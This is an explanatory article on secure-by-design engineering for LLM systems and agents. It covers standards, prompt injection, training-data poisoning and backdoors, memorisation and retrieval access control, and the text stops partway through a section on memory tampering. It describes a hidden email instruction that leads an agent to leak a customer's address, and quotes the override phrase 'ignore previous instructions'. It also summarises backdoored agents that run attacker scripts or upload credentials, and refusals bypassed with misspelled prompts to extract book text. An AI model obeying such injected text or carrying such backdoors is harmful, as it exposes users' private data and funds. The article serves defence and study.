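# Secure by design for large language model systems and AI agents: data, architecture, APIs and change management

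## What secure by design means for a language model system

Secure by design is an engineering approach in which a product's makers decide how it will resist attack before they build it, and follow that decision through development, operation and retirement. The older approach is to release the product first and fix each weakness after someone finds it.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, trained on text, that continues or answers the text it receives. Companies now build LLMs into products that answer customers' questions, search records and write code. Many of these products are agents, meaning systems in which an LLM chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little or no step-by-step human direction. A tool is a function or service that the agent can call, such as one that queries a database or sends an email.

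Most of what makes ordinary software secure applies unchanged to LLM systems. But they also have their own weakness, because nobody yet knows how to make an LLM reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the text it should only read. Much of secure design therefore involves building the rest of the system so that this weakness does little damage.

### Origins of the idea

The principles behind secure by design are older than the term. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder examined computers shared by several simultaneous users with different access rights. They reported that tests of many such systems had shown that users could get information they had no right to, and that no complete method existed for building a large system without flaws. They instead offered eight design principles, drawn from experience, that tend to make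 flaws fewer and less serious.

Three of the eight principles on the 1975 list recur throughout the security of LLM systems. Least privilege means giving each component only the access its current task needs. Fail-safe defaults mean that the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object against the requester's authority. A further principle from outside the list, defence in depth, means using several layers of protection so that the failure of one does not expose the whole system.

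The reasoning behind fail-safe defaults applies directly to LLMs. A mistake in a rule that grants access usually causes a refusal, which a user soon reports, while a mistake in a rule that forbids access allows access that should have been refused, which goes unnoticed in normal use. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier authority check, because the authority may have changed since. They presented all eight principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one needs careful review.

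The phrase "secure by design" owes much of its current popularity to a campaign of that name that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began in 2023. CISA's main text for the campaign, *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*, was first released in April 2023 and expanded that October with agencies from twelve other countries. It defines a product as secure by design if its makers have built it to protect reasonably against attackers gaining access to devices, data and connected infrastructure. The protection need only be reasonable, and the agencies expected such products to still have vulnerabilities. They objected that manufacturers had left customers to install patches and adjust settings at their own expense, and they wanted safe settings included in the base product at no extra charge, as seatbelts are in a car.

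The October text also covers makers of AI systems, though it says some practices may need modification. In August 2023, CISA officials Lai and Spring had already argued in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* that AI is a type of software and that its engineers had skipped too many ordinary precautions. They wrote that problems specific to AI matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure, because an attacker who can break into the server doesn't need to fool the model. In November 2023, CISA (2023) and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published guidelines for secure AI development, which 23 cybersecurity organisations endorsed.

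Secure by design has had modest results in ordinary software. More than 200 manufacturers have signed the campaign's pledge, according to CISA's *Secure by Design* page. Yet a CISA review of August 2026, described in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026), found the same avoidable coding errors year after year. Of the entries in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, 41.5% belong to types that have ranked among the 25 most dangerous nearly every year since 2019. CISA recommends eliminating whole classes of weakness at the source, which also removes bugs nobody has found yet. *CISA’s former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in November that the campaign's former leaders, Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, had launched an organization to continue the work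 outside government.

### A European standard and a guide to agents

Two later documents turn the general idea into specific demands on AI systems.

The first is the European standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The technical committee on securing artificial intelligence at the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) wrote it. ETSI issued an earlier version as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted the full standard on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. Such a standard is binding only if a law or contract makes it so.

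The standard sets out 13 principles across five life-cycle phases: four for design, five for development, one for deployment, two for maintenance and one for end of life. Each principle has numbered provisions, which use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The standard covers AI models and systems in general, including generative AI, but excludes systems that academics build only for research and will never deploy. It doesn't treat agents separately. The closest provision applies least privilege, requiring that an AI system have only the permissions on other systems that its function needs.

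The second document, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, is entirely about agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC, 2026) first published it on 1 May 2026, with CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) in the United States and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom as co-authors. It is guidance and has no legal force. The NSA (2026) release lists the five groups of risk that the guidance covers: excessive privileges, insecure design and configuration, unexpected behaviour, the interconnected structure of agent systems, and the difficulty of tracing who or what caused an action.

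ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access, which is stricter than many companies' practice. They also advise treating AI security as part of ordinary cyber security rather than as a separate discipline. Lai and Spring took the same position three years earlier.

### The parts of an LLM system

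An LLM by itself only turns text into text, so it cannot open a database or send a message. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, does everything else that an agent appears to do. This software assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and keeps its memory.

The context is all the text the model receives when it produces an output: instructions, the user's request, documents and tool results. Some of that text comes from retrieval, in which the harness fetches stored documents and places them in the context. Some comes from memory, the notes that the harness saved during earlier tasks. A tool call in the model's output is just text in an agreed format that names a tool and the values to pass to it. The harness reads the call and either runs it or rejects it. Most of these parts communicate through application programming interfaces (APIs), the defined channels through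 which one program requests something from another.

A hypothetical online shop has a customer-support agent that reads incoming email, looks up accounts, keeps notes on past cases, issues refunds of up to $50 and sends replies. The shop rents its LLM from a model company and reaches it over an API, but its own engineers wrote the harness. This arrangement is common, and ASD’s ACSC and its partners warn about a similar system in a scenario where an agent sorts support tickets and retrieves account information. An attacker compromises a scheduling component that the company had added without reviewing its privileges. The agent keeps relying on remembered authorisation decisions, a shortcut that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted in 1975, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

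Suppose a customer writes to the shop to say that a kettle arrived cracked and to ask for a $30 refund. The request crosses a series of trust boundaries, which are points where data or requests pass between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees.

1. The harness collects the email. Anyone in the world can write to the support address, and the sender's name on an email is weak evidence of who wrote it. This is the boundary between strangers and the shop.
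2. The harness builds the context from the shop's standing instructions, the email, the refund policy and any notes on this customer. The policy comes from a document store and the notes from memory. Each has its own boundary, because other people, including the writers of earlier emails, may have shaped what it holds.
3. The context goes to the model company's API. Personal data has now left the shop for another firm's computers, and text from a component that the shop did not build comes back.
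4. The model's output is a call to look up the customer's account. Between the model and the harness lies the boundary that matters most for an agent: a stranger's words helped to produce this request, and the harness is about to run it with the shop's own credentials.
5. The account database returns a record, which the harness adds to the context. Customers typed some of its fields themselves, such as delivery instructions. Other fields are private and should reach nobody but the account's owner.
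6. A second tool call asks for a refund of $30, and the harness passes it to the payment service. At this boundary text turns into money.
7. The harness sends the reply that the model has drafted. Whatever the reply contains is now outside the shop for good.
8. Finally the harness saves a note on the case. Text that began in a stranger's email may thus enter the context of a later case, when no one remembers where it came from.

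ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend security controls at every point where information enters or leaves such a system, and they explicitly include tool calls and running the model. A filter on incoming email would cover only the first of the eight steps.

### Why the model cannot serve as a security boundary

Suppose the sender of the email has added a line below the complaint about the kettle, in white text on a white background, telling the assistant to look up a different customer and include that person's home address in the reply. The harness puts the hidden line into the context with everything else. If the model follows it, the database answers a correctly formed query and the mail system sends a correctly formed message, so no component has malfunctioned in the ordinary sense.

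This is prompt injection, in which text in the model's input makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. It is usually called indirect prompt injection when the attacker has no direct access to the system and plants the text in something the system will later process, such as this email.

Telling the model never to obey instructions in emails cannot be the main safeguard. In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's NCSC, explained why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for security professionals who assumed they had met the problem before.

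SQL injection is an almost 30-year-old attack on websites backed by databases. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. Suppose a web page asks for an order number, and a badly written program pastes whatever the visitor types into the middle of a command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a number can then change what the command does, and perhaps read the entire database. The fix is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, as a value for the gap. The database engine treats the command and the value differently, so nothing the visitor types can become a command.

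An LLM has no such gap to fill. It processes its input as a single sequence of tokens, or short pieces of text, and predicts each next token from all the previous ones. The shop's instructions and the stranger's email are both in that sequence. Developers can put labels around the email, but the model processes those labels as more text. They can also train the model to give the shop's instructions priority, which makes it more likely to do so but doesn't guarantee it. David C described such methods as attempts to overlay a distinction on a technology that does not have it, and concluded that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

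That conclusion rests on how current LLMs work, not on a measurement, and David C presented it as very likely rather than proven. A future kind of model might keep instructions and data separate internally. Partial defences still help. For example, marking external text as data makes injection harder, and David C recommended it. But David C warned against products that claim to stop the attack completely, and against filters that look for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword the same demand in endless ways. Such filters also break the rule of fail-safe defaults, because they let through everything their authors did not foresee.

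The second difficulty is that a model's outputs are probabilistic. The software that runs the model normally picks each token partly at random from the likely ones. As ASD's ACSC and its partners note, an agent may take different actions even when the prompts appear identical, because of this randomness and small differences in the rest of its context. A passed test therefore shows only that the model refused on that occasion, while complete mediation requires a check that gives the right answer every time.

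Repeated attempts can defeat a model that resists almost every attack. If a model resists 99% of malicious emails, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 emails succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. The 99% figure is only for illustration, and real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better, and a shop that notices the failures can stop the attempts early. For that reason, David C advised logging failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack while the attacker is still refining it.

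On this account, a more useful comparison is the confused deputy, a program with legitimate powers that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. The sender of the email may not read other customers' accounts, so the sender tries to get the shop's agent, which may read any account, to do it. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy in ordinary software, but David C called LLMs "inherently confusable" and concluded that designers should assume the model will sometimes be fooled and limit what happens then. The worst case to plan for is an attacker with direct use of every tool the agent can call. The most important safeguards are deterministic rules in ordinary code, which give the same answer whatever the model outputs. Some risk will remain after the chosen mitigations are in place, and a system that cannot tolerate this residual risk may be a poor use for an LLM.

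LLM systems are an exception within the secure-by-design campaign because CISA prefers to eliminate a class of weakness at its source, and no one has a way to do that for prompt injection. Developers therefore can't rely on waiting for a cure. Even when a complete cure exists, adoption takes time. David C wrote that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and became rare in websites only after a decade of breaches. The CISA review that Zorz described still lists injection flaws, a broader family, among the errors attackers exploit most.

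David C offers a rule of thumb, taken from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when an LLM processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. In the shop, a customer who has proved their identity may see their own account, so the agent could look up that account and no other. But no customer may issue a refund, and a stranger may not see any account. Taken literally, the rule therefore prevents the agent from refunding the kettle while the email is in its context. Dividing the work between separate components is one way to solve this. The advice to keep agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks also favours restricting the agent. An agent that reads personal records and pays out money does not obviously qualify, so the case for running it depends on how tightly the surrounding software confines it.

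### Who is responsible for what

Three roles in ETSI's standard carry most of the duties, and one organisation can hold several of them.

| Role | Definition | In the shop's case | Typical duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Creates or adapts an AI model or system | The model company, and also the shop, whose engineers built the harness | Document data, models and prompts; test before release; provide security updates |
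| System operator | Deploys an AI system in its infrastructure or maintains it | The shop | Test before deployment; log system and user actions; plan for incidents |
| Data custodian | Controls permissions on the data and its integrity | The shop's staff in charge of customer records and help articles | Ensure that the system's use suits the sensitivity of the data |

A company that rents a model may think of itself only as a customer, but by writing the harness and the standing instructions it has adapted an AI system and also taken on a developer's duties. The agentic guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners divides its advice among similar roles, though it includes vendors and omits data custodians. Its advice is chiefly for developers on design, for developers and vendors on development, and for vendors and operators on deployment and operation.

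When developers cannot resolve a threat, ETSI requires them to tell system operators about it, so that the operators can account for it in their own analysis. It also requires operators to tell end-users. The model company must therefore tell the shop plainly that its model remains open to prompt injection, and the shop must then decide which powers the agent should still have.

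## Preparing and protecting training data

Training an LLM has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next token in a vast body of text, most of it copied from the public web. In fine-tuning, the developer or a customer trains it further on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers, to suit it to a particular task. Both stages adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. No one can reliably remove a single document's influence from the weights afterwards, so a mistake in the data may mean retraining the model.

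Training data can take in harmful text, and private text in it can leak. The first risk includes data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in the training data to make the trained model misbehave. Attackers often aim to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger. Ordinary testing tends to miss a backdoor because the model works normally without the trigger.

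The online shop rents its model and can't inspect the data the model company trained it on. But suppose its engineers plan to fine-tune the model on 20,000 old customer emails and the shop's replies, so that the agent writes in the shop's style. Strangers wrote half of that text, and much of the text is personal.

### Collecting data and recording its source

To avoid storage costs and copyright trouble, maintainers publish many large datasets as lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label. Everyone who wants the data downloads it separately, and by then the content at an address may have changed. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that an attacker could buy domains whose owners had stopped paying for them and put new content at the old addresses. The attack is called split-view poisoning, because the maintainer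 and the downloader see different content. In ten image datasets, $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. For two of the largest, $60 would have bought control of 0.01%. The researchers knew of no real attack of this kind.

A cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, solves this problem. Any change to the file gives a different code, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same code. The maintainer publishes the hash of each item next to its address. The downloader recomputes the hash from each downloaded file and discards any file that doesn't match. Six of the ten datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues reported the weakness.

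The check also discards a lot of good data, because websites resize and recompress images for innocent reasons. In one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Hashes that tolerate small changes would keep more images, but an attacker can craft a poisoned image that still matches.

A matching hash shows that data has not changed since it was hashed, but not that it was clean to begin with. Many developers train on Wikipedia's regular snapshots, for example, which its software makes by copying articles in a predictable order. An attacker who edits an article just before it is copied can get the edit into the snapshot, even though volunteers soon undo most vandalism on the live site. The snapshot's hash would still match, because it would be computed from the poisoned version. Without editing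 any articles, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way, not counting the effect of rate limits and bans. They proposed copying articles in random order, or holding the snapshot back while trusted moderators review recent edits.

Text crawled from the web has no curated original to compare it with. A developer can hash its copy on arrival to detect later tampering, but the hash can't reveal problems already in the text.

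Provenance records, which show where data came from and what was done to it, help developers investigate poisoning discovered after training. ETSI warns in its standard that developers will probably discover poison in public data only at that stage, if they discover it at all. It requires them to document how they obtained such data, where it came from and how the model uses it. It also recommends recording at least the address of each page and the date and time of collection. If someone later reports that a website served poisoned text in March, the developer can check whether it collected anything from that site that month.

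NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), co-written with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends keeping such records in a ledger where people can add entries but cannot alter old ones. Whoever changes the data signs the new version cryptographically, so that others can verify who made the change. Before each training run, software checks the database's certificate, and if the check fails, the developer stops the run and audits the data. These controls expose an employee or intruder who alters data after collection, but they don't detect a page that was already harmful when the developer collected it.

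### How little poison is enough

Earlier research on poisoning pretraining data assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the data, often 0.1%. On that assumption, large models are fairly safe, because 0.1% of a huge dataset is more text than most attackers could plant.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption in what was then the largest experiment of its kind. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). In the main runs they used about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also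 varied the amount of clean text in some runs and repeated each setup three times, training 72 models in total.

One data-poisoning experiment planted a behaviour chosen because it was easy to measure. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested.

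The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them held 420,000 tokens. That was 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model, and 0.0035% of the tokens used to train the smallest model. The attack worked about equally well on both, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times as high for the smallest model.

If an attacker needed to poison 0.1% of the tokens, the largest model would require about 155,000 documents of that length and the smallest about 7,000. If 250 are enough for both, a larger dataset only gives the attacker more places to put them. Spot checks also become nearly useless, because a reviewer who read 10,000 random documents from a dataset of 155 million would have about a 1.6% chance of finding even one of the 250. If a filter removes 90% of the poisoned documents, the attacker can plant 2,500 so that about 250 remain.

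The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how often the backdoor worked.

The result covers only a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and a more complicated one might need more examples. It also covers only models of up to 13 billion parameters, and leading models are much larger. The pretraining experiments did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related test, further clean training slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. The researchers also put the documents into the dataset themselves, whereas a real attacker would have to get them in from outside.

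### What later experiments changed

It now looks feasible for an outsider to poison training data by posting comments on web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often such comments would end up in training data. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of a sample of crawled pages. Of the comments inserted into copies of such pages, 71.9% survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters used for a large open dataset. Together, these rates imply that about 0.13% of attempts would succeed. An attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents would therefore have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which automated posting could manage. Planted advertisements would fail, because their text doesn't appear in the scraped page. The comparison with the 250 documents in the 2025 experiment is rough, because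 those documents were much longer than these comments, which averaged under 40 words.

A backdoor can also survive later training and make an agent run an attacker's command. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to train each model as an agent that runs commands on a computer. The most effective poison looked like ordinary technical writing, such as notes on a software change, and stated that a certain kind of file path calls for a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of requests containing such a path, and the smallest did so for 13.1%. Ordinary tests of ability did not reveal the backdoor.

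That attack used far more than 250 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of test requests. This result comes from a single training run and a rarer trigger that was less effective even before the cut. A few hundred documents can make a model produce gibberish when triggered, but the evidence does not show that so few, planted in pretraining, can reliably make an agent act dangerously.

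Researchers also disagree about whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning, and the answer may depend on what the attacker plants. Graf and colleagues poisoned training data to make models favour one company over its rival, and found that larger models kept less of that bias after fine-tuning on clean data. About 40% of the effect remained at 65 million parameters, and under 15% at 709 million.

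In fine-tuning, an attacker needs fewer examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents to do what the user asked but also, once the system date reached 2026, to upload the user's credentials to an attacker. Across 161 runs, training never installed the backdoor with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, whatever their share of the data, but often did with about 1,000 or more. Adding clean data didn't prevent the backdoor and helped to conceal it. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent often uploaded credentials before the trigger date too, which made the attack easy to notice.

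Adding clean data to poisoned data can create a backdoor that the poisoned data alone would not. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists made for other users, it answered 72% of prompts mentioning Michael in German, and none of the others. They suggest that the poisoned lists alone don't show whether German goes with the name or with the task of listing numbers, but the clean lists show the same task without the German, so the model associates German with the name.

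Testing the suspicious batch by itself would therefore have revealed nothing wrong. The result also makes one piece of official advice look unreliable as a defence against backdoors. In 2025 the NSA and its partners recommended adding enough clean data to outnumber a small amount of poisoned data, so that the model "forgets" the poison.

The percentage of poisoned data still matters for some attacks. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used a model with a hidden bias in favour of a subject, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, to write short answers to everyday questions. Other models fine-tuned on those answers acquired the same bias. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000, so the outcome depended on the share of poisoned examples.

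The poisoned share of the data also matters when an attacker only wants to make a model worse. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. Its relative increase on clean text roughly followed Δ ≈ Cε<sup>a</sup>, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are constants fitted to the measurements. The constants vary with model size and training length, but the damage shrinks as ε shrinks. Developers should therefore still limit how much of the data any one source supplies. That limit constrains these two kinds of attack but does little against a backdoor that needs a few hundred documents.

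### What filters catch

Filtering is the most obvious response to poisoned training data. The NSA and its partners recommend filtering with software that looks for statistically unusual examples before training. ETSI requires developers to check and sanitise data, and to do so again when they revise a model in response to user feedback.

Such filters work best on poisoned examples that look strange. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test in which researchers hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones and tried several anomaly detectors. The poisoned examples read like ordinary questions and answers on the right subject. Most detector configurations found none of them, and the best had an F1 score of 0.378 out of a possible 1. F1 combines the share of flagged examples that are poisoned with the share of poisoned examples that are flagged.

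Knowing exactly what to look for may not be enough either. Draganov and colleagues deleted every answer that openly referred to the favoured subject, then gave another LLM a full description of the attack and had it filter the rest. In a separate test, they had a model paraphrase every answer. Neither approach consistently stopped the transfer, nor did any other data-level defence among the 11 they tried. However, most of these datasets were entirely poisoned, which favoured the attacker.

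Results are better for images with captions. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter that looks for patterns shared across a dataset. In tests covering 19 attack configurations, the filter suppressed a variety of attacks. It also removes some clean data, and attackers who know how it works remain a problem.

Filtering is still worth doing because it removes crudely poisoned data and makes attacks harder, but restricting who can contribute data gives developers more assurance. The NSA and its partners advise organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they cannot examine it properly. That is practical for a shop's fine-tuning set, but hardly for a company pretraining a general-purpose model.

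### Memorisation and private data

A model memorises a training sequence when its weights encode that sequence so strongly that the model gives it a very high probability. Extraction means getting the model to output it. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the standard test, in which the tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from the training data and checks whether it produces the other 50. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 99%, it will reproduce the rest of the passage in about 61% of attempts. At 90% per token, the figure falls to about 0.5%, but someone who tries a thousand times would still succeed about five times on average.

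Safeguards on commercial models do not reliably prevent extraction of training data. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four commercial models the opening of a book and asked them to continue it word for word (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). For the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered 76.8% of the text from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 at first refused, so the researchers sent many randomly misspelled versions of the request until one worked. They then recovered 95.8% from Claude and 4% from GPT-4.1. Most of their attempts on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

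A famous novel probably appears many times in web data, unlike a customer's complaint, which appears once. The experiment therefore shows that extraction from commercial models is possible, but not how likely it is for a private record. An attacker may also use membership inference, which means trying to work out whether a given record was in the training data without recovering its full text. That alone can be revealing if the data came from a clinic, for example.

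Developers can protect private data in several ways, some with stronger guarantees than others. They can remove sensitive records, or mask them by replacing real details with realistic invented ones. Software finds card numbers and email addresses easily because they follow fixed patterns, but it is much more likely to miss a sentence about the neighbour at number 12 who has just had a heart operation. Removal therefore reduces the amount of private data but does not guarantee that none is left.

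Deduplication means removing repeated copies of the same text. The NSA and its partners recommend it because duplicates distort what a model learns. It also helps privacy, since each repetition makes the model more likely to memorise the text. Near-copies, such as an email quoted in every later reply, are harder to find than exact ones. Deduplication also leaves one copy in place, which a model can still memorise.

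Differential privacy is the only one of these remedies with a mathematical guarantee. Let M be a training method that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Differential privacy limits how much including any one record in the training data can change the probability of someone learning something from the trained model. The number ε sets that limit, and δ is a very small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, including a record can make any outcome at most about 11% more likely. With ε = 8, it could make an outcome nearly 3,000 times as likely, so the formal guarantee is very weak.

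The usual way to achieve this for a neural network is to cap each example's influence on every weight update, then add random noise. The noise hides individual records, but also rare details that would have been useful for the model to learn. The NSA and its partners note this loss of accuracy, and warn that the computation privacy techniques require may limit their use. The guarantee also covers only a single record, and one person may have several. If a customer wrote 20 of the emails, the bound for all 20 is 20ε, so an ε of 0.1 becomes 2 and the factor rises from 1.11 to about 7.4. A developer can treat all of one person's emails as a single record, but must then add more noise.

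The remaining option is to keep secrets out of the training data, because a model can't memorise a record it never received. Weights have no access controls of their own, so anyone who can query the model might extract what it has memorised. A database is usually a better place for facts about individual people, because it can check who is asking and its owner can delete a record the same day. Retrieving those facts when the model needs them brings other risks, which fall under controls on the documents and memory that a system reads.

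### Access and separate environments

Training data needs protection from unauthorised reading and writing. An attacker with read access can steal private records without having to extract them from a model, and one with write access can poison the data. The experiments above suggest that changing a few hundred or a thousand examples may be enough. ETSI requires everyone involved, including end-users, to protect sensitive training and test data against unauthorised access. Where training data or model weights could be confidential, developers must put proportionate protections in place.

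ETSI also requires separate environments for development and for tuning models, with technical controls that enforce the separation and least privilege. Training data that is not based on public sources may be present only in the training and development environments. This separation is especially important for agents, because if the live harness's credentials also opened the training store, an attacker could use one successful prompt injection to copy the data or add to it. A written rule would not prevent this, so the live system must have no credentials for the training store and, ideally, no network route to it.

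The NSA and its partners recommend encrypting the data in storage and in transit, which protects it if someone steals a disk or intercepts a transfer. They also recommend securely erasing drives before reuse or disposal. Neither measure stops someone with legitimate access, so the signed record of changes matters inside the organisation too.

### What changes in the shop

The shop gives up its plan to train the agent on customer emails because the agent writes to strangers. ETSI's rule that a system's use must suit its data also covers training data. Guidance from the NSA and its partners also supports the decision, advising that an AI system's output generally be treated as being as sensitive as the data that went into it.

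Staff write a few hundred sample replies to invented complaints. The engineers record who wrote each reply and when, store its hash, and fine-tune the model in an account that the live harness cannot reach. The model receives facts about real customers only through the account lookup, and only for the case it is handling. Each new version of the training set also requires testing the model again before release.

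The shop also decides never to train automatically on the agent's past conversations. If a customer sends a malicious email and a member of staff replies, the customer controls only the email in the resulting training example. But if the agent replies and the attack succeeds, the example also includes a reply that follows the attacker's instruction.

None of this reveals what data the model company trained on. The shop can ask for assurances about the data, as it can for signed model files, but the company can say only that it knows of no poisoning. Hu and colleagues conclude that checking an agent's actions before they run is the more practical defence, because nobody can guarantee clean data. The risk of poisoned data, like the risk of prompt injection, is therefore a reason for the shop to keep its $50 refund limit in ordinary code.

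## Controlling the documents and memory a system reads

Weights have no access controls, so the shop's agent gets facts about customers through its context instead. ANSSI's *Security recommendations for a generative AI system* (2024), a guide from France's national cybersecurity agency, notes that an organisation can manage users' access rights to data fetched this way only if its storage software allows it.

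The harness must then check those rights every time. Documents and saved notes also give attackers a longer-lasting way in than a single malicious email, because the system may read the same planted text in hundreds of later cases.

### How retrieval works and where access rights get lost

Most retrieval systems work in five steps.

1. Software splits each document into passages, often a few hundred words long, so that the context need not hold a whole manual.
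2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. A vector database stores the vectors alongside the passages.
4. When a question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the database looks for the closest passages. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, (q · d) / (|q| |d|), where q is the question's vector and d the passage's. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.
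5. The harness takes the k closest passages and places them in the context with the question.

Access rights usually get lost during the first three steps. The indexing software reads the company's files through its own account, which can open all of them, and it copies their permissions only if an engineer has set it up to do so. A spreadsheet that only the finance team could open may become forty passages that the system can retrieve for anyone. Copied permissions also go out of date when a manager withdraws someone's access to the original file.

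Suppose the shop's staff and its email agent share one document store. A fraud analyst and a customer both ask when the shop refunds damaged goods without a photo, and the harness retrieves three passages (k = 3).

| Passage | Similarity to the question | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a false damage claim | 0.91 | Fraud team |
| Exceptions that managers may approve | 0.88 | Fraud team, managers |
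| Refund policy | 0.84 | Everyone |
| How to report damage | 0.79 | Everyone |
| How to send a photo | 0.75 | Everyone |

The analyst should get the first three passages. Without a filter, those passages would also be in the customer's context, and the system would rely on the model alone to keep the fraud team's list out of the reply.

If the harness filters after the search, the database finds the same three passages for the customer and the harness removes two. The answer is then based only on the refund policy, although two more permitted passages would have helped. With k = 2, no passages would be left. If the database filters before the search, it compares the question only with passages the customer may read and returns all three public ones.

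Filtering before the search is the better default because it gives complete results and forbidden text never leaves the database. However, it relies on copied permissions, which may be out of date. A careful design therefore also checks the few passages it finds against the current permissions in the original file system. Under the rule of fail-safe defaults, a passage with no recorded permissions should stay out of the results.

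Either filter works only if ordinary code supplies the user's identity. If the model fills in the customer number when it calls the search tool, a hidden line in an email could change that number. The shop's harness therefore searches only public passages until the customer logs in through a link, and then adds that customer's own case notes. ANSSI also advises reviewing an AI tool's access rights as soon as an organisation activates it and regularly afterwards, for example every month, because updates may change those rights.

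### Tampering with the document store

Access filters control who can read a passage but don't check whether it is true. An attacker who can add or edit a document can plant an instruction for the model or a false claim. Suppose the shop's document store included a public customer forum. Someone could post that customers must confirm their card details on a certain website before a refund, and word the post like the question customers usually ask. The search would rank the post highly, and the agent might repeat it to everyone who asked.

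Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, planted malicious text in documents, web pages, emails and other material across 3,240 test cases. Two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, handled the cases using the same model. The researchers checked whether the text entered the agent's long-term memory and, when it did, whether it influenced the answer to a related question in a new session.

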